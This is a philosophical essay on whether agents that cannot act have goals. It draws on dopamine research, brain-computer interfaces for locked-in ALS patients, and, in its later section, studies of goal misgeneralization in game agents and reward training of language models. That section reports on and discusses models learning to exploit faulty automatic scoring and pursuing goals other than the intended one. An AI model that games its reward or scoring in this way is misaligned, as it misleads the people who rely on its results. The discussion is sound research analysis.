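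But participants pressed a button in both versions, so the experiment compared presses that affected the juice with presses that didn't, rather than moving with not moving. The evidence that people learned in the second version is also fairly weak. They became faster to respond on juice trials than on tasteless ones, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In addition, the scanner measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine.

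Other scans suggest that the dorsal striatum is sensitive to how much a reward depends on a person's actions. When people pressed a button for money and the experimenters varied how much pressing mattered, the participants' judgements of their influence followed their actual influence. Part of the dorsal striatum was more active in sessions where their presses had a large effect. *Neural Correlates of Instrumental Contingency Learning* (Liljeholm, Tricomi and colleagues, 2011) examines how rewards that come with and without an action both contribute to learning what the action does. An unearned reward can therefore teach the gardener something about her own behaviour.

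Experiments on rats cast doubt on the neat division between critic and actor. According to *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007), rats needed the ventral striatum to learn how to get a reward, while the dorsal striatum was important for performing what they had learned but not for learning it. If the human brain works this way, the ventral striatum does more than predict reward. Its activity after an unearned reward may then be part of a system for learning actions, a possibility the scans alone can't rule out.

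### What dopamine signals

The recordings support the claim that a learning signal can occur without an action, but whether dopamine is a signal about *reward* is more controversial. Pober notes that Berridge (2012) and Jeong and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the brain structures that Schroeder identified compute reward. Pober thinks the prediction-error model is still safe because, as far as he knows, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values.

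Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals learn causal associations. On the prediction-error account, a free drop of juice produces a burst of dopamine because the juice is better than the animal expected, and the burst strengthens whatever led up to the juice. On a causal account, the burst marks the juice as an event whose causes are worth learning, so the animal connects the juice with whatever reliably came before it.

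Neither account requires the animal to act for the signal to occur, since an animal can learn the causes of something it didn't bring about. But the causal account would be a problem for the signal reading, because animals also have good reason to learn what causes electric shocks. If the signal shows only that an event matters, we can't use it to tell whether the animal wants the event or wants to avoid it. A defender of the signal reading would need some further fact about the animal to settle that, as with the program that only predicted juice.

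The disposition reading would be weakened less, because a system that learns causes is well suited to detecting when an outcome depends on the agent's actions. Such a system would also be less likely to conclude that the gardener's kettle caused the rain.

Both the causal account and Williams's learning rule, which contains no representation of causes, can explain why free rewards weakened a response in the experiments. We therefore can't tell from changes in behaviour which account is right. To decide between them, experimenters have to find cases in which the two accounts predict different dopamine responses.

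### Does goal-directed thought die out in paralysis?

The monkeys and the people in the scanners could move. The most direct evidence about people who can't comes from patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many late-stage patients can still move their eyes or a few other muscles, and doctors call them locked in. Patients who have lost even these movements are completely locked in, and can communicate only if a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands, works for them.

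*Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (Kübler and Birbaumer, 2008) pooled results from 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases, who had trained with these interfaces at different stages of paralysis. Most had tried to control slow changes in their brains' electrical activity. Locked-in patients could learn to communicate this way, but attempts to train people who were already completely locked in had failed.

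Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thinking might die out in these patients. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*. Normally a situation prompts a response, the response has an effect, and the effect keeps the response going. Someone who is completely paralysed may intend to turn her head or call for a nurse, but nothing happens. After enough failures, she should stop forming such intentions, much as Skinner's pigeon mostly stopped hopping once he withheld food. In *Ideomotor silence*, Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012) linked the idea to lost learning in rats paralysed by the drug curare, but called their own proposals speculations.

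If the hypothesis were true, paralysis might be less of a problem for reinforcement-based accounts, because the gardener would gradually stop thinking about how to get her flower beds watered. A theorist could then say that her goal had faded along with her ability to pursue it. But people can stop planning for something and still want it. A thirsty woman who has given up trying to call a nurse still wants water, and would be very glad if the nurse brought her some.

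Some learning could continue even if the hypothesis is true. *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* argues that responses learned through their effects may at least partly die out, while Pavlovian conditioning still works well enough to allow communication. A patient in this condition would resemble a critic without an actor. She could learn, for example, that footsteps in the corridor mean company, but she would no longer think of ways to get it.

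The hypothesis rests on failures that have several other possible explanations. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that complete paralysis can make it impossible even to detect whether a patient is conscious. A patient who gives no usable answer may have lost the ability to form intentions, but she may instead be asleep, have trouble concentrating, or produce brain activity that the device can't read.

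Early evidence also suggests that severe paralysis leaves some learning intact. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes one late-stage patient with no reliable control of movement. Using a brain-computer interface, the patient learned to group stimuli as healthy people do, though perhaps more slowly. The paper calls its results preliminary because they come from a single person.

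### A man who asked for soup and music

Silvoni and colleagues say that a single completely locked-in patient could disprove the hypothesis by learning to communicate with a brain-computer interface that he had never controlled before.

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who comes close to meeting this condition. Doctors diagnosed him with ALS in 2015, when he was about thirty. He lost his speech within months and later communicated with his eyes, first through a commercial eye-tracker and finally through a device that measured eye movements electrically, which last worked for him in February 2019. A month later, surgeons implanted two 64-electrode arrays in areas of his brain involved in movement.

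At first the researchers asked him to answer questions with the eye movements he had used before, and to try to move his hands, tongue and feet or imagine moving them. None of this produced a signal from the implant that they could use. On the 86th day they had a computer turn the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone, which he could hear rising and falling. He changed the tone on his first attempt. By day 98 he could match it to a target, and from day 106 he used it to choose letters, holding the tone high for yes and low for no.

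During part of the training, he heard a short sound when he succeeded. In the training blocks just before spelling, he was right on 4,936 of 5,700 trials, or about 87 percent. He spelled roughly one character a minute and produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days he tried. On those days he asked for a head massage from his mother, goulash soup, a beer through his feeding tube, and an album by the band Tool played loud. He invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. More than a year after the operation, he wrote that his biggest wish was to have a new bed and go to a barbecue the next day.

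These wishes probably did not begin when the speller started to work. He had to practise controlling the tone, but nothing suggests that he had to learn from rewards to ask for soup or music. He resembles an agent that gets a new switch and uses it for things it already wants. This case helps the disposition reading, which requires giving an agent just enough power to act without changing what it wants. An implant that reads a few neurons comes closer to this than any of the imaginary cures, because it left the man in the same bed with the same family and the same muscles.

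If his wife had happened to put on the Tool album during the months when he couldn't communicate, he would presumably have got something he wanted then too.

The training also supports a broader definition of behaviour. The success sound followed a change in the firing of neurons, not a bodily movement, so on Dretske's definition the man had done nothing that the sound could reinforce. Silvoni and colleagues regard the training as a case of learning by reinforcement. But the researchers had told the man what to do, so he may simply have understood the instructions and worked out a method. Nobody knows what he thought about to change the tone.

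He may not have been completely locked in. The condition has no standard clinical definition, and Chaudhary and colleagues found slight differences between his eye movements for yes and for no even after he could no longer use them to communicate. These differences appeared only over tens of trials and were not reliable from one session to the next. Three of the paper's authors judged which of his messages were intelligible, and family members or experimenters sometimes had to agree on what a misspelled phrase meant. Even so, his request for a particular band's album is hard to explain unless he wanted to hear it.

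Birbaumer himself helped write both this paper and the later analysis by Silvoni and colleagues, who conclude that the extinction hypothesis needs to be reformulated because of this case. They report that the man had been completely paralysed for only about four months when the new method first worked. He had also used the same spelling scheme before, although controlling a tone with his brain was new to him. A supporter of the hypothesis can therefore argue that his goal-directed thoughts hadn't had time to die out.

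But the original hypothesis included no prediction of how long this should take, so its supporters could say the same about almost any successful patient. His early failures also weaken the evidence from earlier patients. If the researchers had given up after 85 days, he would have looked like another completely locked-in man who had lost the ability to form intentions. The results would have been the same whether he had no wishes or had many and could not express them.

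More accurate devices have not yet provided a better test. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man in his forties with ALS whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 percent accuracy more than eight months after surgery. But he could still move his eyes and neck when he joined the study, as Silvoni and colleagues point out.

### People who never moved

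All these patients had lived active lives before they fell ill. The man who asked for soup had eaten soup before, and he had spent years getting things by speaking, reaching and walking. His case is good evidence about the gardener after her stroke, but much weaker evidence about her daughter, who never had such a past.

The evidence about the daughter is therefore indirect. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* reports that monkeys quickly learn the value of pictures that come before juice, even when they see one picture at a time and have nothing to choose. But those monkeys, like the animals and people in the other experiments on unearned rewards, had moved all their lives, so none of this work shows how a reward system develops in someone who has never moved.

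A device like the one the man used could help answer this question, because using it doesn't require memory of moving. If a woman who had been paralysed from birth learned to control a tone and then asked for the window to be opened, it would be very hard to deny that she wanted things. Researchers could also test whether she used the tone more when it brought something she liked. If she failed, however, we would be as uncertain about her as we are about the completely locked-in patients.

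This evidence applies even less to Strawson's Weather Watchers. Even if Wendy had neurons that an electrode could read, she can't direct her thoughts at will, so a tone would rise and fall without her controlling it. The man with the implant was already an agent when the researchers arrived, because he could listen to their instructions and try to follow them.

One theory behind the extinction hypothesis would apply to Wendy directly. In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024), Birbaumer explains the successes and failures of brain-computer communication partly by a motor theory of thinking. In the version that Silvoni and colleagues trace to Aristotle and William James, thoughts come from the perception of movements. If every thought began this way, a creature that had never moved would have no thoughts, and Strawson would be wrong to suppose it could long for sunshine. But Silvoni and colleagues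 propose widening the theory to include the senses, because the man learned to control a tone without moving. And patients who spent decades moving before they were paralysed can't show whether a mind could have started without movement.

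## The goals of trained AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Engineers can log every reward an AI system gets in training, whereas nobody has a complete record of the rewards that shaped a monkey or a patient. Engineers can then stop the system's learning, change its surroundings and watch what it does. If reinforcement determined an agent's goals, they should be able to work out a system's goals from the log. Researchers who worry about what powerful AI systems will pursue after training disagree about whether this would work.

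### What a reward strengthens

Suppose a company trains a robot to water gardens by giving it a reward of 1 whenever it wets a dry flower bed. According to a view that AI safety researchers have debated since 2022, the robot need not learn to want reward. A reward strengthens whatever processing inside the robot led up to it, such as recognising dry soil and steering towards the tap. None of that processing has to be about reward, so a well-trained robot may pursue wet flower beds and be indifferent to the reward itself.

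Williams's learning rule fits this view. The reward only affects how far the learner's adjustable numbers move. The resulting policy chooses actions based on the situation and doesn't need the reward as an input. The company can therefore delete the software that calculates rewards before selling the robot, and the robot will water gardens as it did before.

Now suppose sensors in the soil trigger the reward, and it rains while the robot is charging. The robot gets a reward, and the learning rule strengthens whatever it was doing at its charger. Because the robot's choices make no difference to the rain, changes of this kind cancel out on average. A robot whose only rewards came from rain would pick up some accidental habits but no interest in wet flower beds. Rain can fulfil the goal of a robot that has learned to water flower beds, but the robot had to acquire that goal from rewards it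 earned.

This definition fits the gardener who owns a hose. Her daughter, who has never moved, would have no goals if she learned only by having her actions reinforced, though brains also learn to predict rewards.

The view also conflicts with defining goals by reinforcement. An agent's behaviour may aim at something other than what strengthened it, and experimenters have produced agents for which this is true.

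### The coin and the wall

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

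Only the coin had ever caused these agents to receive a reward. If training had continued with coins in random places, getting the coin would have strengthened whatever led to it, and reaching the end of the level would not have. The disposition reading therefore implies that the coin was their goal, which is hard to reconcile with their running past it. A defender of the history reading can reply that the coin and the end of the level always came together in training, so the agents' history doesn't settle which was the goal. Dretske's theory had the same difficulty with Mickey, who only ever met humans and human-like sounds together.

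The agents did respond somewhat to the coin, since they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. They did much better when the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels.

Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. In another game, agents got a reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys, and each chest used up a key. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

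The CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues tested the two separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one that the character could walk through. If the actor had been pursuing the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

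In CoinRun, the coin caused the reward, the critic gave its highest values to being at the wall, and the actor headed right. A passive agent would have only the critic. If we took away the agent's controls and showed it recordings of the game, the critic's estimates would still rise as the character approached the wall. On Pober's theory, where desires are expectations of reward, these estimates are the nearest thing the agent has to a desire. Schroeder's theory is harder to apply, because the reward came from the game's code and not from a representation of the coin inside the agent.

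The experiment also weakens a method used throughout the debate about passive agents, which is to imagine what they would do if they could act. The CoinRun actor's behaviour was poor evidence of what its critic valued, even though the two had trained together. Training had never included a wall with anything beyond it, so no situation had arisen in which the two would differ. Similarly, if a paralysed woman recovered, what she pursued might differ from what her brain had learned to value while she couldn't move.

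### Could a system learn to want reward?

The CoinRun agents learned from pixels and probably had no concept of reward to pursue. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a lot of text about reinforcement learning before its training with rewards begins. Its early answers can therefore include thoughts about what will score well, and a reward can strengthen those thoughts as it does other thoughts.

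This leads to an argument that training may favour systems that do want reward. Suppose one model cares about tidy programs, another about elegant proofs and a third about getting a high score. The first may do well on programming tasks and the second on mathematics. The third has a reason to do well on both and to exploit any mistakes in the scoring. Its advantage grows with the variety of tasks and the number of mistakes. This is consistent with the view that reward works by strengthening what is already there, since across many tasks it may strengthen the pursuit of reward most.

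However, training that favours high reward also favours anything that reliably accompanies high reward, as the end of the level accompanied the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food or love than about leaving descendants.

A motive or a trick also has to appear before training can favour it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on training language models with faulty automatic scoring. It reports that a model can't learn to exploit a scoring error if it is too weak to produce an answer that triggers the error. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning such exploits even after experimenters primed it, unlike similarly sized models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model that exploits a scoring error doesn't necessarily want reward, since it may just have learned a trick that worked.

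Reward that a model did nothing to bring about doesn't favor one goal over another. If a grading fault marks every answer correct, a model whose goal is to write tidy programs scores as well as one whose goal is to get high scores. The second model's goal is fulfilled, though the model did nothing to cause this. This is passive fulfilment in an AI system, and as with the watering robot, the goal must have come from something other than this reward.

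### Desires attached to a model of the world

The agents so far learned what to do without necessarily planning. The blog post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent that plans. It describes the system as two characters, an agent called DEDRA and a little demon that edits her desires. DEDRA has a model of the world, and her desires are scores attached to things in that model. The demon can see the reward signal but doesn't understand the world. When a reward is higher or lower than DEDRA's desires would predict, the demon makes whatever she is thinking about more or less desirable to her.

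The demon needs no action from DEDRA. If the gardener's daughter is thinking about thunder when it unexpectedly rains, and rain is rewarding, thunder becomes more desirable to her. The demon could also attach the reward to the wrong thing, such as a kettle she happened to be thinking about. Suppose the thought of the kettle scores 0, the rain is worth 10, and the demon corrects half of any error. The kettle's score rises to 5. If she next thinks of the kettle on a dry day, the predicted reward is 5 but the actual reward is 0, so the score falls to 2.5. Another such day lowers it to 1.25.

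Accidental desires of this kind tend to fade because later experience contradicts the predictions behind them. Under Williams's rule, accidental habits drift, and nothing similar corrects them. An agent that can't act but updates its predictions may therefore learn more reliably from unearned rewards than an active agent that updates its policy.

DEDRA may also come to want the reward signal itself, if she is thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrives. The post gives a reason to doubt that this would usually become her only desire. A child learns that sweets predict certain rewards, and only later learns that certain signals in the brain predict them too. By then the child expects the rewards, so the demon has nothing to correct and the desire for sweets remains.

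A paralysed planner of this kind, unlike the earlier bell-and-juice learner, would be attracted to what it scores highly. DEDRA's design already connects high scores to choosing, and removing her limbs doesn't change that. The gardener's daughter may be like this planner if she can choose what to attend to or think about.

Wendy, the Weather Watcher who can't direct even her thoughts, is harder to classify. The post defines "desires" as whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both options are available and under consideration. Wendy never has two options, so by this definition she has no desires, even if her brain gives snow a high score.

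"Goal" can mean two things. A *target state* is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to bring about. A *success metric* is a quantity the agent uses to measure how valuable a state is. Reward is usually a success metric, and agents acquire target states by learning which states lead to more of it. After training ends, a system's target states may stay fixed while the metric no longer has any effect.

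A Weather Watcher that learned from sunshine would have a success metric but no target states. The sun-lover with the lever has both, but most of its reward comes from sunshine, while the only state it acts to bring about is a pressed lever. We can say that it got something good on a sunny day, by its own metric, without saying that it was trying to make the sun shine. That seems right for the gardener watching rain from her window, too. But this distinction doesn't solve the problem of the rain forecaster, whose program also measures success by a quantity.

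### Outputs that change what comes next

Butlin (2022) thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet, and offers a stricter account on which a system has goals only if it has learned in a particular way. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, doesn't seem to pursue anything, but it meets Dretske's conditions. In training, some internal pattern comes to occur when the image shows a panda, and the pattern comes to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation.

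He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. One of DQN's moves may earn no points but lead to a position where it can earn many. Its learning rule passes credit back from those points to the earlier move, so DQN learns to make that move for the sake of the later points. AlexNet can't learn to do this, because its answer about one image doesn't affect which image comes next, and its training only compares each answer with the correct one.

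Butlin therefore proposes two conditions for being an agent, and he holds that all and only agents have goals in his sense:

- the system produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning;
- that process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

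A system whose outputs affect nothing fails the second condition. The rain forecaster therefore has no goals, which is a welcome result. The learner that only heard a bell and received juice has none either, since it had no outputs. More surprisingly, the sun-lover with the lever isn't an agent on Butlin's account, so it doesn't even have the goal of getting paid. Pressing the lever brings a payment but doesn't affect the next day's weather or anything else the sun-lover will face. Computer scientists call tasks like this bandit problems, and Butlin says that systems built to solve them are not generally agents.

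The gardener's daughter may meet Butlin's second condition without moving her body. If she can turn her attention from the roses to the sky, she changes what she sees next, and her brain can learn which shifts of attention lead to something rewarding. This would explain a goal of *seeing* rain more easily than a goal that it rain, because her attention doesn't affect whether it rains.

Butlin also argues that a program remains an agent when engineers freeze it after training, as they often do, so that it no longer learns. His reason is that its earlier learning explains the outputs it still produces. This argument relies on those outputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to the stroke patient, who can still learn but has lost most of hers.

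On this account, whether a system has goals depends on its history, so two systems can behave identically even though only one has goals. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and train a second network to copy it, as they would train AlexNet. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to what its moves led to. He also accepts that Swampman, the chance replica of an ordinary man, would not be an agent at first. Dretske's theory has the same implication, so anyone who found it implausible there will have the same objection to Butlin's account.

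Butlin's account concerns which systems are subject to a standard of success because of how they came about. He doesn't intend it to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so Wendy could long for snow without meeting his conditions.

A language model doesn't meet the conditions while it is only learning to predict the next word of existing text, because its predictions don't affect that text. When it is trained with rewards, each word it writes becomes part of the input for its next word, and the reward depends on the whole answer. This seems to meet both conditions, provided that the answer affects the reward.

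### Language models rewarded at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed that condition. They trained language models on mathematics problems with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. Answers with rewards above the group's average become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely.

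Normally, an answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct. In one version of the experiment, each answer had a 50 percent chance of receiving that reward, regardless of its content. Other versions rewarded a chosen wrong answer, or any answer in the requested format. Before this training, the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 49.4 percent of the problems in the MATH-500 test. The table shows how much its score changed after training.

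| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

The probability of the random reward made little difference to the eventual gain. The model improved whether each answer had a 70 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of a reward, though at different speeds. When no answer got a reward, the model did not change.

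General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from most of the flawed rewards, but Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The two OLMo models made significant gains only when rewarded for correct answers.

Even if most of the answers that random rewards reinforced were correct, that wouldn't explain why the rewards helped. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so most of the answers it discouraged would have been correct too. Random rewards should therefore produce drift with no overall direction, by the same averaging argument that applies to rain.

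Shao and colleagues attribute the direction to a feature of GRPO called clipping. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these can change the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the limit is 20 percent either way, then once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than that, the method ignores pushes that would move it further but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

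If a token starts with a probability of 10 percent, both limits can affect it, and they tend to pull it back to where it started. A token that starts at 90 percent can't reach the upper limit, because rising by a fifth would take it past 100 percent. Only the lower limit affects it, and once its probability falls below that limit, only upward pushes remain. So random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

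Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program, which it could not run, while working out 65 percent of its answers. It was right much more often when it did this. Training with random rewards raised the figure to over 90 percent. Shao and colleagues also got the model to write more Python without reward training, by making its answers begin with a statement that it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points but lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

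When clipping was removed, by any of three methods, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement. Training without clipping was unstable, and some runs improved by chance while others got worse. This is what the averaging argument implies for a reward that no action affects.

Several later papers dispute how much the gains mean. The models' training data may have included the test problems, which is known as contamination. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues had themselves found a clear advantage for correct rewards on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the models. The other rewards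 changed scores there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in the models as the source of a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen with some questions if the model had merely started using a better method.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how evenly the model spreads its choices. It also reports that none of the datasets it used for training are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence against overlap in the training data, but the model may still have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, in which clipping has a negligible effect and the gains depend on how strong the model already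 is. It concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question claims that reward training improves reasoning. They argue that the trained model should at least beat the original model with a standard prompt, since prompting requires no training. If part of a reported gain only corrects for an underestimate of the original model's ability, there is less improvement to explain. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

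In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), experimenters trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, again with random rewards. Some strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and others came alone. The results differed sharply, although neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics. The experimenters also gave two starting models identical answers and identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The effect of an unearned reward evidently depends on what the learner already tends to do and what its situation prompts it to do.

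Nearly all the pigeons in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment ended up pecking, much as the Qwen models ended up writing Python. The causes differed, but in both cases a reward that didn't depend on what the learners did moved many of them toward the same behaviour.

These results make it risky to infer a system's goals from what its training strengthened. An observer who saw only that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21 points would naturally conclude that it had been rewarded for correct answers. If it had been rewarded for wrong answers, that conclusion would be almost the opposite of the truth. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still strengthened mostly sound reasoning.

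Chandler's formula avoids the mistake about random rewards because it requires the strengthened action to have caused the outcome, and writing Python didn't cause the rewards. But it does so by leaving open what the model wants. The training changed what the model did, and there is no reason to think it gave the model any interest in coin tosses.

### A test for goal-directed behaviour

Since training logs can mislead, one might ignore history and test for goals directly. Langosco and colleagues use a test that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, which compares two explanations of what a system does. On the *agent* explanation, the system is pursuing some reward function R. On the *device* explanation, it is just following some fixed rule d. If τ is the observed sequence of events, the two probabilities are:

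agent probability = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

device probability = Σ over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent probability is higher on average. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where a system could move up, down, left or right and each accessible square was a possible goal. One system kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent, though one with the wrong goal. The probability was about 0.07 for another system, which had memorised a single route and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere.

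For a Weather Watcher, the result depends on how we calculate p(τ | R). In one popular formula, it is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward in the sequence. Suppose Wendy watches the weather for three days, and each day is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy. She has only one possible action, so the device probability of any sequence is 1/8. Her two possible goals are loving the sun, which gives +1 for each sunny day, and hating it, which gives −1 for each sunny day. The two goals have equal priors.

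If all three days are sunny, the formula gives a probability of about 0.39 for a sun-lover and 0.02 for a sun-hater. The probability for an agent is the average of the two, about 0.21, which is higher than 0.125. The formula therefore suggests that Wendy is an agent, and about 95 percent likely to be a sun-lover. That is absurd, because it treats the weather as her doing. The formula suits a world where the agent's choices determine what happens.

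The words "on average" prevent this mistake in the final verdict. The agent probability averages exactly 0.125 over the eight equally likely sequences, the same as the device probability, so Wendy doesn't count as goal-directed. The other method that Langosco and colleagues mention avoids the mistake from the start, because it takes p(τ | R) from what a system would do after being trained to maximise R. Wendy would do the same thing whatever R was, so every sequence has a probability of 0.125 under every goal, and her behaviour gives no evidence about which goal she has, or whether she has one.

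The test can also go wrong if the observer is mistaken about what a system can do. Suppose somebody watches the gardener after her stroke without knowing that she is paralysed. She seems able to go anywhere in the house but stays at the window all day, so the test would give strong evidence that she is an agent whose goal is to be at the window. Once the observer knows that she can't move, her staying there is no longer evidence of that goal.

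Langosco and colleagues say that their version of the test is hard to use outside small examples, because it needs a sensible prior over goals and the calculations soon become too large. More computing power wouldn't help with Wendy, because the test measures whether behaviour is directed at a goal, and she has no behaviour that could be. An engineer could still inspect a paralysed machine and find that its critic gives high values to sunshine, as Langosco and colleagues found that their critic gave high values to the wall.
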